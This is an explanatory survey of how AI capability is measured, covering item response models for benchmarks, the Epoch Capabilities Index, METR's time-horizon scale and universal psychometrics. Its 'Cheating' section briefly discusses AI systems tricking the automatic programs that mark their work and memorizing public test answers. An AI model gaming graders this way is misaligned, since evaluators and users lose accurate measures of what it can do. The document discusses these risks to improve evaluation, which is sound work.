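Cong and colleagues tried to explain why some pupils' answers are harder for language models to mark. Answers were harder to mark when they matched the reference answer less closely in meaning, appeared to contradict it, or were unlike other pupils' answers. The relationships were modest. On one of the two datasets, the correlation between difficulty and agreement in meaning with the reference answer was −0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in difficulty.

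Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Scales++*, replaced estimated difficulties with demand ratings. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate every item from 0 to 5 on 16 dimensions, using rubrics from Zhou and colleagues. They clustered the items by these ratings and tested the system on one item from each cluster. For each dimension, they fitted an S-curve to the results, showing how the system's success changed with the rating. They averaged the 16 curves' predictions to estimate its chance of success on each untried item. The final score combined these chances with a cluster-weighted average like the one in tinyBenchmarks.

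They tested the method on the 95 newest of the 395 language models that Polo and colleagues had used. The figures are average errors in percentage points over the whole leaderboard.

| Method | About 72 items | About 287 items | About 573 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Item response method from tinyBenchmarks | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Demand ratings (Scales++) | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

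Ratings of the text did slightly better than parameters fitted to 300 older systems, and they needed no past results. With more than a few hundred items, though, selecting items at random did as well as using the ratings.

The ratings are most useful for benchmarks without public item-level results. Bean and colleagues used one such benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard academic questions, to estimate the scores of six recent models, including GPT-5. With 1% of the questions, their error was 3.5 points, compared with 5.3 for random selection. With 2%, their error was 2.9 points, compared with 3.2 for random selection. The error in a total score can be small even when the forecasts for individual items are poor, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

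### Too few systems to calibrate on

Many AI benchmarks have far more items than systems taking them, which makes estimates of item difficulty imprecise. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the error in an item's parameters shrank with the square root of the number of test-takers, so halving the error took four times as many. A system's answer to the same question can change from one attempt to the next, and repeating the question reduces that noise but doesn't add a test-taker.

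Evaluators can respond by pooling results. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) set up a shared repository for evaluation results in a common format. They fitted item response models to three of its datasets, including the science questions of GPQA Diamond and the word-guessing game Wordle Arena. The Wordle games were generally harder than the GPQA questions and varied more in difficulty. The team therefore expects GPQA to go quickly from hard to saturated (nearly every system does well) and Wordle Arena to keep producing challenging cases.

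Another response is to get more information from each answer. On a multiple-choice question, some language models reveal the probability they give to each option. Suppose one system gives the right option 0.9 and another gives it 0.4, and both give every other option a lower probability. Both choose correctly, so ordinary marking gives each a 1. Takayama and Shimizu's fractional-response model uses 0.9 and 0.4 instead. For systems that reveal only their answer, it keeps the 1 or 0, and it fits the same two-parameter curves to both kinds of data.

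In simulations, adding AI systems whose records contain probabilities made the estimates of the item parameters more precise. Starting from 100 systems with right-or-wrong records, adding 50 with probabilities reduced the estimated error slightly more than adding 100 with right-or-wrong records. Adding systems with right-or-wrong records to 100 with probabilities initially increased the error, because the method gives noisy and precise records equal weight. The ability estimates for the systems already in the pool changed little in either case. The simulations assumed that probabilities are less noisy than right-or-wrong records and have the same average, which may not be true of real data.

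Real data violated the second assumption. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU records for 6,544 entries, of which 6,465 had probabilities, 57 had right-or-wrong marks and 22 had both. This let them include well-known systems for which only marks were available, such as versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3. But the 22 systems with both records tended to get higher ability estimates from their marks than from their probabilities. Much of the gap arises because a system that gives the right option a probability of 0.6 on every question averages only 0.6, yet picks the right answer every time. When Takayama and Shimizu counted only whether the most probable option was right, the average results from the two sources came much closer, although individual systems still differed.

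The extra precision may also be unavailable for some of the systems people most want to measure. Some providers don't release option probabilities, and a system that reasons at length before answering has no single probability to record at the start. The method can still place these systems on the scale, but only by using their marks.

### Too many relatives

Large pools have a different weakness, because many of the models in them are closely related. Developers often make a new language model by training an existing one a little further, so hundreds of models can share an origin and the same gaps in knowledge. Kipnis and colleagues collected 6,875 language models from only 1,355 users. They concede that, in the extreme case, treating such models as separate test-takers is like testing several batches of clones.

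If 100 unrelated systems attempt an item and half succeed, the standard error of that success rate is 5 percentage points. If the 100 are ten groups of ten identical copies, the standard error is about 16 points, but software that assumes independence will still report 5. When many of the tested models share an ancestor, an item that is hard only for that family can also look hard for AI in general. Takayama and Shimizu found some sign of family similarity in one MMLU subject, where many descendants of Mistral's models formed a separate band on a plot of ability against average probability.

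Kipnis and colleagues answer that human pupils also share schools and curricula. When they kept only the latest model from each user, the distribution of scores barely changed. That is reassuring about scores, but it doesn't test whether the difficulties of individual items would change. Keeping only one model from each family would test this more directly, but it would discard most of the data that made the large pool attractive.

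### Questions the systems have already seen

Public test questions often end up in training data. A system that has memorized an answer will get the item right however hard it is, and if many systems have memorized it, the published estimates will understate the item's difficulty. A short test makes this worse because there is less to memorize.

Kipnis and colleagues trained three small Llama models on one version of their short test, and scores on that version rose by 5.8 to 8.1 points. When they shuffled the answer options, the gain fell to between 1.3 and 3.9 points. On a second version with different questions, the gain was at most 3.3 points and sometimes close to zero. Evaluators can therefore keep a second set of questions in reserve, or draw an adaptive test from a large bank so that no system is given the same short list each time.

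Neither precaution can remove the effects of leaked questions from the records used to estimate the item parameters. Kipnis and colleagues could not check thousands of models for leaks. They argue that their reconstructed scores will stay accurate as long as new systems memorize about as much as the old ones did. That argument works for predicting a benchmark score, which memorization also inflates, but it doesn't show that the ability estimate measures anything other than memorization.

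### When a new generation joins the pool

When evaluators set the average ability to zero, adding stronger models lowers the ability estimates of all the others, but shared items can correct for this. A more serious problem arises when the new models change which items separate strong systems from weak ones.

Suppose ten knowledge questions and ten arithmetic questions share one scale. The older systems differ mostly in what they know, so the knowledge questions have a discrimination of 1.5 and the arithmetic questions 0.5. The two-parameter model ranks systems that took the same questions by the sum of the discriminations of the questions they got right. Then a new generation of systems is far better at arithmetic but knows little more. The strongest systems now stand out for their arithmetic, and refitting the model reverses the two discriminations.

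| Older system | Knowledge right | Arithmetic right | Weighted score, old pool | Weighted score, enlarged pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| B | 3 | 7 | 8 | 12 |

System A's estimated ability was higher than the other system's and is now lower, although neither system has changed an answer and each still has 10 out of 20 correct. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) warns that people who expect "capability" to mean accuracy can easily misread such results, since systems with equal accuracy can differ in ability.

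The retest by Bean and colleagues suggests that old parameters can also fail on new systems. One tinyBenchmarks estimator uses only the item response model to predict answers to untried items. With parameters from 300 older systems, its estimates of the 95 newest systems' scores were off by 6.2 points with 72 items and 8.1 points with 573. More items should have reduced the error, so the problem is probably the fitted model. The newer systems may have had different strengths, or 300 systems may have been too few to fit a model with three abilities.

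Polo and colleagues recommend refitting periodically with newer systems to keep the item parameters current, but this can reorder old results, as it did with A and B. Freezing the parameters keeps past results stable, but it means judging new systems by what separated the old ones.

A third option is to estimate knowledge and arithmetic separately. A would then stay ahead on one and B on the other, whichever models joined the pool. One ability may not be enough even within a single MMLU subject. In Takayama and Shimizu's data, one underlying dimension accounted for 64% of the variation between items in high school psychology but only 26% in abstract algebra. However, estimating abilities separately takes more data and doesn't produce the single ranking that indices such as the Epoch Capabilities Index provide.

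## What do single-number scales of AI progress measure?

Two widely used scales of AI progress give each system a single number, even though systems can differ separately in knowledge and arithmetic. They are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organization Epoch AI, and the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Epoch measures a benchmark's difficulty by how poorly AI systems score on it, while METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people.

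### How the Epoch index joins benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. They use the curve of the two-parameter model but treat a whole benchmark as one item, with the share of questions a system gets right in place of its probability of success:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. How steeply the score rises with capability depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a system from failing most of them to passing most of them.

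Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. To fill the gaps, they link benchmarks much as testers link two exams, but through systems that have scores on both. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 2, and one system scores 88% on the first and 12% on the second. Its capability is one unit above the first benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the second's, so the second benchmark is two units harder. Another system has a score only on the harder benchmark, where it got 50%. It is therefore one unit more capable than the first system and should score about 98% on the easier benchmark. Two benchmarks with no systems in common can be linked through a third.

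Real slopes are unknown too, so one shared system isn't enough. Ho and colleagues kept only systems with scores on at least four benchmarks. They then fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, minimizing the squared errors in the predicted scores plus a mild penalty on extreme values. The difficulty estimates are least certain for the newest and hardest benchmarks, because most systems score near zero on them. The curve is almost flat there, so very different difficulties would predict nearly the same scores. Ho and colleagues think they have somewhat overestimated these difficulties.

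As with any item response model, someone has to choose the zero and the unit. In the paper, WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, has difficulty 0 and slope 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, on its high setting, scores 2.65. The public index instead uses two AI models as fixed points, much as Celsius used the freezing and boiling of water. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5, on its medium setting, gets 150. Epoch planned to hold those values roughly steady as it added benchmarks, and later reported having 41. The fixed points keep the whole scale from drifting, but a new benchmark can still move other systems relative to those two, so the index remains population-dependent.

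### What ten points are worth

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the public index and roughly 0.7 to 0.8 units apart on the paper's scale, so ten points is about 0.4 units. The best systems were gaining 0.55 units a year when Ho and colleagues wrote, which makes ten points equal to eight or nine months of progress at that time.

A ten-point gain on the scale multiplies the odds of a right answer on a given benchmark by the same factor wherever a system starts, but that factor varies a lot between benchmarks because it depends on each benchmark's slope.

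| Slope per index point | Odds multiply by | A system at 10% rises to | A system at 50% rises to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (roughly WinoGrande) | 1.5 | 14% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 23% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 45% | 88% |

Epoch AI publishes fitted curves of this kind, which convert an index value into an expected score on each benchmark. A small gap in index value can correspond to a large gap in score. In Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-5 nano, at 138.8, scored 8% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while GPT-5 mini, at 142.0, scored 19%. These results alone imply a slope of about 0.3 per point, but two neighbouring results are far too few to determine the curve.

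### METR's time horizon

METR introduced its scale in March 2025. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs for it, at which a system succeeds half the time. The formula is another S-curve:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (log of horizon − log of human time)))

With base-2 logarithms, each unit of difficulty represents a doubling of the time humans take. Each task's difficulty is already set, so METR estimates only two numbers for each system, its horizon and its slope. These give the system's characteristic curve, plotted against demand.

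No existing benchmark had both tasks easy enough for GPT-2 and tasks hard enough for the systems of 2025, so METR combined three sets of tasks, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. The easiest set has 66 single steps in software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The hardest, RE-Bench, has problems designed so that most experts can make progress in eight hours.

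In December 2025 METR measured Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Those two points determine the curve relating task length to the chance of success. Task length doubles about 3.4 times between 27 and 289 minutes, while the odds of success fall from 4 to 1 to even, so each doubling cuts the odds by about a third. A one-hour task is 2.3 doublings below the 50% point, so the odds are about 2.5 to 1, or a 71% chance of success. On a task that takes a person eight hours, the chance would be about 43%.

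The same curve puts 95% success at tasks of under two minutes. That is well outside the range of the two published points, so the exact figure means little, but it shows how much the task length depends on the choice of 50%. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a chart built on 50% success doesn't address reliability, which he regards as the main weakness of generative AI.

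Even the ranking of systems can depend on the threshold. A hypothetical rival to Opus 4.5 with a 50% horizon of three hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes would rank lower on the headline 50% figure. But it would be the better choice for any task shorter than about 40 minutes, because its curve is steeper. METR publishes both horizons, which are enough to redraw the curve.

### Running out of hard tasks

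To measure a system's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the system fails as well as tasks that it solves. By late 2025, it was running short of tasks that the best systems failed. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) acknowledged that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less and that the best systems could already complete many of them.

METR's first remedy was a larger task suite, described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). It also moved its tests to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 systems it had measured before, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available. The new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error, which is mild evidence that the scale gives similar results when the tasks change, though the margins were wide.

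The larger suite helped only briefly. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called it nearly saturated. That month METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, twice the previous record, but with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) concluded that nobody could tell whether progress had really sped up. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

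Claude Mythos Preview then reached the end of the scale. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing a report in The Decoder, gives its horizon as "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks took people that long. With five tasks and a true success rate of one half, the standard error of the observed rate is 22 percentage points. On a curve as flat as that of Opus 4.5, an error of that size corresponds to more than two doublings, so those five tasks alone could make the estimated horizon too high or too low by a factor of four. The easier tasks help less than one would expect from so many, because a system that solves nearly all of them could have almost any horizon above their length.

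Marcus replies that the suite still has plenty of headroom if the success threshold is set at 80% or 95%. A higher threshold does move the measurement back to lengths where METR has many tasks, but it also makes the result more sensitive to faulty tasks. If 5% of the tasks had a broken marking program that rejected every solution, no system could score above 95% on the whole suite.

METR chose to build harder tasks, and published its update on 20 November 2026. The full title of the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the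 old ones, and more open-ended tasks that no program can mark. It reports that gains continued on the tasks with checkable answers. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) passes on a report by The Information that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

Results on the open-ended tasks were much weaker. METR had its researchers score AI evaluations designed by AI models, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while systems a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". That is hard to reconcile with none of the designs being useful, unless a design could meet the bar without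 being useful. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to stay hard to establish.

### Difficulty from AI scores and difficulty from human time

Fitting difficulty to AI scores captures which tasks are hard for AI systems, while human completion time may not. According to Second Thoughts, METR's scale rests on the presumption that an hour-long task is harder than a one-minute task. But adding up ten thousand receipts, for example, takes a person days and a computer almost no time. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praised the care that went into METR's tasks, including one in payment processing that takes experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes, but called the graph's premise flawed.

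Human time has a different advantage, which is that a task can be given a difficulty before any AI system has tried it. A manager who knows that a job would take a good programmer an hour can use the curve for Opus 4.5 to forecast its chance of success, even if the job is new. The Epoch index can't do this. It gives a new benchmark a difficulty only after several systems have been tested on it, and it never gives one to a single question because it uses only benchmark averages. When used to predict success on new tasks, METR's horizon is in effect a one-dimensional demand scale.

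The scale's drawback is that it depends on which people are timed. An engineer who maintains a program will fix a fault in it faster than a contractor who has never seen the code, so the same task can have two difficulties. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's sample of people was very small and biased towards its own peers. The problem is worse for longer tasks, because few organizations can pay enough experts to spend weeks on each one, so researchers have to estimate the times instead of measuring them. If every task's time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double but the growth rate would stay the same. If only the longest tasks had inflated times, progress would look faster than it was.

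The two scales agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the systems METR had measured to fit a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, then checked it on the rest. The fit accounted for 85% of the variation (an R² of 0.85), compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. The fitted horizon in minutes is exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58), which is about three hours for GPT-5. A gain of ten index points makes the horizon roughly four times as long. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because AI systems have improved at almost everything since 2019 and any two sensible measures will therefore rise together. It would be better evidence if the scales agreed about which of two systems released in the same month was more capable.

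Both scales also support claims that progress is speeding up. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability grew by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR used Anthropic's own version of the index in November 2026 to estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Such ratios assume that a unit at the top of the scale equals a unit lower down. As with the Rasch model, a good fit can't establish this.

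Ho and colleagues have a partial answer, because METR's time horizons also seemed to start growing faster at about the same time, doubling every four months instead of every seven. Minutes are real units with a true zero, but twice the task length need not mean twice the ability, and treating each doubling as an equal step is a choice too. Ho and colleagues also recommend their method only as a prompt for further investigation, because when they ran it on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

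### Which tasks count

An index of benchmarks has the same gaps as the benchmarks in it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning and is far from covering all economically useful work. The weighting is also partly arbitrary, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without changing any questions. Ho and colleagues respond that users who disagree with the selection can apply the method to their own set of benchmarks.

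METR's suite is mostly software work, and METR itself listed ways in which the tasks differ from real work. A program marks every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. None involves working with or against other agents, few involve a scarce resource, and few carry a penalty for mistakes. Witkin quotes this list and concludes that we learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace many knowledge workers.

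Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart, or inferred from ECI scores, badly overstate what AI can do in real research. Evidence from inside OpenAI supports part of this argument. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If typical tasks in those bands take three and six hours, an S-curve through the two rates crosses 50% at a little over two hours, far short of a working week. The figures aren't strictly comparable with METR's, since OpenAI's come from its own employees' work and METR's from a fixed suite of tasks, but OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original ones.

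It is less clear whether the growth rate is also wrong. In March, OpenAI's success rates were 23% and 13%. The same rough calculation gives a horizon of just under an hour for that month, which would mean a doubling time of about five months, somewhat longer than METR's 3.6. Naam finds that the 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. On the 50% figures, METR's suite seems to overstate the length of real tasks that AI can handle much more than it overstates the pace of improvement.

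### Cheating

A system can cheat by having seen the answers in training or by tricking the program that marks its work. METR keeps most of its tasks unpublished to guard against leaks, which Marcus approved of, but its automatic marking is still open to tricks. An evaluator who catches a trick must decide whether to count the run as a failure or leave it out, and the choice can change the result a lot. At the task length where Opus 4.5 succeeds 50% of the time, changing one run in ten from a success to a failure would lower the success rate to 40%. If success rates at other lengths shifted to match and the curve kept the same slope, the time horizon would halve to about 2 hours 25 minutes.

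For many benchmarks Epoch has only the average score, often from an outside source, so it can't remove individual suspicious answers. Combining several benchmarks gives some protection, because a system's other scores dilute an inflated score on one benchmark, which may also stand out as a poor fit.

Widespread cheating affects the two scales differently. If every system had memorized the same benchmark, Epoch's method would mostly lower its estimate of the benchmark's difficulty, and the systems' estimated capabilities would change little. METR bases a task's difficulty on how long humans take to do it, so if every system learned to exploit METR's marking programs, every system's time horizon would lengthen.

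### Strengths that one number hides

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't cleanly capture AI capability. They chose one for simplicity, to see whether it would work. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for 81% of the variation. Its errors differ by model family. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which requires understanding images, several Claude models do worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models do better. Greg Burnham of Epoch found that two dimensions explain most of the variation in benchmark scores, and called the second "Claudiness". Epoch now also publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics.

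*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) divides the index further, into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. The best AI models are ahead of every human group on the scientific axis, though the paper suggests that this reflects breadth of recall more than skill at doing science. Human experts still lead on fluid intelligence. The positions of the human groups are uncertain because four of the ten runs produced a slightly different arrangement, which shifts the predicted dates when AI overtakes them by months or years.

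METR's horizon doesn't show similar differences. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Part of that spread may come from differences in how long the tasks would take a person, but a horizon would not capture the rest.

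## Can one scale measure humans, animals and machines?

The difficulty values used in the Epoch index and METR's time horizon could change if the evaluators tested other systems or timed other people. Universal psychometrics is an attempt to define difficulty by the task itself, so that a person, a rat and a computer program could all be measured on one scale.

Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and Hernández-Lloreda set out this programme in *Universal psychometrics* (2014), and Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, expanded it in his book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017). In *Measuring Cognitive Abilities of Machines, Humans and Non-Human Animals* (2012), the same three researchers had called its subject matter the "machine kingdom", which includes any artificial, biological or hybrid individual or group.

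### Why a machine can't have an IQ

Psychometrics is the most mature and most human-centred way of evaluating intelligence, according to *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013). An IQ of 100, for instance, is the average score in a human population. The percentiles in the Levels of AGI ladder are also relative to human performance.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, reject the idea of a machine IQ because AI systems don't form a species or any other homogeneous sample. Anyone can also change a sample of programs by adding copies. Suppose 80 of 100 programs solve item X and 20 solve item Y, so X looks much easier. If somebody adds 200 copies of a program that solves only Y, the success rates become 27% for X and 73% for Y, and Y looks easier.

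Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that would work for any subject, at any level of intelligence and any speed, and would give a usable score whenever the tester stopped it. But a common scale doesn't require a common test. *Universal Tests* (2017), a chapter of Hernández-Orallo's book, points out that a medical thermometer would melt in a volcano, but it measures temperature just as a volcanologist's instrument does. A test that assumes nothing about its subject would also be very inefficient for humans, because testers already know a lot about them. So *A short note on estimating intelligence from user profiles* (2013) defines the field as evaluating any kind of subject "with or without universal tests".

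### Difficulty as the cost of finding a solution

To find a task's difficulty without a population, Hernández-Orallo asks how much computation it would take to find a solution. He uses a measure from the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which Insa-Cabrera, Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test*, write in this form:

Kt = the smallest value, over all programs that produce the answer, of (program length in bits + log₂ of running time in steps)

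A string of 1,024 letters that alternates between a and b illustrates how the measure works. The program lengths below are made up.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps | log₂ of steps | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store the whole string and copy it out | 1,030 | 1,024 | 10 | 1,040 |
| Write "ab" 512 times | 20 | 1,024 | 10 | 30 |
| Reach the string by a long, roundabout calculation | 15 | about a trillion | 40 | 55 |

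The smallest sum is 30, so that is the string's difficulty. Kolmogorov complexity, an older measure, counts only the length of the program, so it would be based on the 15-bit program, even though that program is impractically slow.

The logarithm comes from how a blind search works. Levin's search procedure tries every program and halves a program's share of the running time for each extra bit of length. It would find the 20-bit program after about 2²⁰ × 2¹⁰ steps, roughly a billion, which has a base-2 logarithm of 30. Each extra unit of difficulty therefore doubles the number of steps the search needs.

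Measuring difficulty in bits goes some way towards what Michell asked of psychometricians, a theory of why one item is harder than another by a certain amount. A bit is the same size whoever takes the test. But the theory describes a search from scratch, and a person who has seen the pattern before doesn't search. Whether difficulty in bits matches difficulty for real subjects has to be tested empirically.

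### The C-test

Hernández-Orallo had begun to test this in the late 1990s with the C-test, which uses letter series like those in some IQ tests. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *C-tests revisited*, gives three examples:

| Difficulty (Kt) | Series | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d |

The series at difficulty 9 moves three letters forward each time. The series at difficulty 12 interleaves two series, one moving back one letter at a time (a, z, y, x) and the other moving forward two (a, c, e, g). A subject's score is the share of correct answers at each difficulty, added up over the range of difficulties.

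The series in the test ranged in difficulty from 7 to 14. Those below 7 looked trivial, and the test's designers found those above 14 really hard. People's success depended on the calculated difficulty, and their scores correlated strongly with their IQ test results. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because Dowe and Hernández-Orallo later called the experimental procedure amateur. The result is interesting because the difficulties came from a formula rather than from people's answers, so a tester can calculate the difficulty of a new series before anyone tries it.

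### Averaging over every environment

Letter series are a narrow test of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence far more broadly, as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever responds to it with observations and a numerical reward.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. It receives a dollar for a correct guess and nothing otherwise. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess. They think almost any game, problem or test fits this format.

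They average over every environment that a computer could simulate because a shorter list would favour systems built for that list. They contrast the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who would still play well if someone changed the rules, with the chess computer Deep Blue, which would be useless until engineers reworked it. They leave out environments that no computer can simulate, since nobody could use them to test a machine.

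The average can't give every environment equal weight, because each environment that rewards going left would then be offset by another that rewards going right, and no policy would beat any other. Some people conclude from results like this, called no-free-lunch theorems, that general intelligence is impossible. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, replies that the theorems assume a problem and its opposite are equally likely, which is implausible when physical laws and living creatures generate the problems.

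Legg and Hutter instead weight each environment by its simplicity:

intelligence = sum over environments of 2^(−K) × expected total reward

K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, and the total reward in any environment can't exceed 1. An environment with a K of 3 has a weight of 1/8, so it counts for 1,024 times as much as a more complex one with a K of 13, which has a weight of 1/8,192.

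The justification for these weights is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. The objection has some force, because the world's orderliness is a reason to give random environments less weight but doesn't justify halving the weight for each extra bit. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted complex environments to count for more, and proposed an adaptive test that moves to harder or easier environments to suit the subject.

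A complex environment can also be easy. A game could have a thousand pages of rules and still reward a player who always presses the same button. The C-test avoids this problem because the program that generates a series is also its solution. For interactive tasks, Hernández-Orallo defines difficulty as the complexity of the simplest policy that does well enough. A policy 80 bits long therefore can't do well enough at any task with a difficulty above 80, because its success would show that the task was easier than that. This means every agent's success must fall to zero at some difficulty, as on an ordinary characteristic curve. That is no longer guaranteed if difficulty also includes running time, unless the tester limits the number of steps.

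### Separating capability from generality

Two systems can reach the same average in very different ways. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) uses two numbers to describe a system's characteristic curve. Capability is the area under the curve, which for a typical S-shaped curve is close to the difficulty at which the system succeeds half the time. Generality describes how completely the system covers the tasks up to its limit.

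To calculate generality, one first multiplies each difficulty by the success rate there and adds up the results over the whole range, which gives the curve's moment. Then:

spread = square root of (2 × moment − capability²)

generality = 1 / spread

Here are three invented systems, on tasks spread evenly from difficulty 0 to 10.

| System succeeds on | Capability | Spread | Generality | Normalized generality | AUROC of difficulty as a predictor |
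|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything below 5, nothing above | 5 | 0 | infinite | +1 | 1 |
| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Nothing below 5, everything above | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 | −1 | 0 |

All three systems solve half the tasks and have the same capability. The AUROC column assumes a forecaster who always rates success as more likely on easier tasks. A task's difficulty perfectly predicts the most general system's results but does not help predict the middle system's. Generality therefore matters for forecasting, because a capability estimate is useful only to the extent that the system tends to succeed on easier tasks and fail on harder ones.

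Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to the letter-series results of 48 people and 12 programs. Two programs that look for arithmetic progressions had capabilities between 11 and 12 but were less general than most of the people. They solved hard series that followed such progressions and missed easy ones that didn't. MagicHaskeller, which was not designed for letter series, fell in the middle of the human range on both capability and generality.

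Machines sometimes score higher than people on generality. In a simple test of learning from rewards, machines running a standard learning algorithm had about the same capability as people but higher generality. On mazes, 496 people averaged only 0.31 in normalized generality, and 13% scored below zero, meaning they did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones.

A low generality value can also mean that the difficulty measure is wrong. Ten rats learned to pick out a new smell from up to 72 they had already met. Researchers had expected a rat to do well up to the limit of its memory and then fail. Instead, the rats' success rate barely changed as the number of smells grew, giving a normalized generality of 0.28. The number of smells was therefore a poor predictor of which trials a rat would get wrong. The choice of measure also matters for machines. Among 419 programs that classify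 iris flowers, the most general was a type of decision tree under one difficulty measure and a support vector machine under another.

These studies don't put rats, people and programs on one scale of ability. The rats did a smell task and the people solved mazes, and normalized generality measures only how closely each group's results followed the difficulty of its own task. For some tests, including one with orangutans, the team had to derive difficulty from the subjects' own results, so difficulty on those tests depends on which subjects were tested.

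### The choice of programming language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. In theory this matters little, because any program can run in another general-purpose language with a translator of fixed length. If the translator takes 50 bits, a 10,000-bit program hardly gets longer. But the C-test's items ranged only from 7 to 14, so a difference of a few bits between languages could reorder them.

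The problem is worse for Legg and Hutter's average, which gives most of the weight to the shortest programs. In a language where a one-bit command sets up a game of chess, chess would have a weight of 1/2, and a program that only plays chess could get one of the highest scores. Hernández-Orallo concludes that the definition can yield almost any performance measure, depending on the reference machine (the language and computer that run the programs).

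He replies by dropping the weights that halve with each bit and adding up the results at each difficulty, as the C-test did. The choice of language can then move items up or down the scale, but it can't give half the total score to one game. Testers can also fix the language in advance and check whether the difficulties it gives match how well real subjects do. This works well enough in practice, but it makes the scale a convention that happens to fit, which is a weaker basis than its mathematical origin suggests.

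### What nobody can calculate

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and there is no general way to know whether a running program will ever stop. Legg and Veness (2011) accept that a calculation can only approach the true value of universal intelligence, and they offer a practical approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

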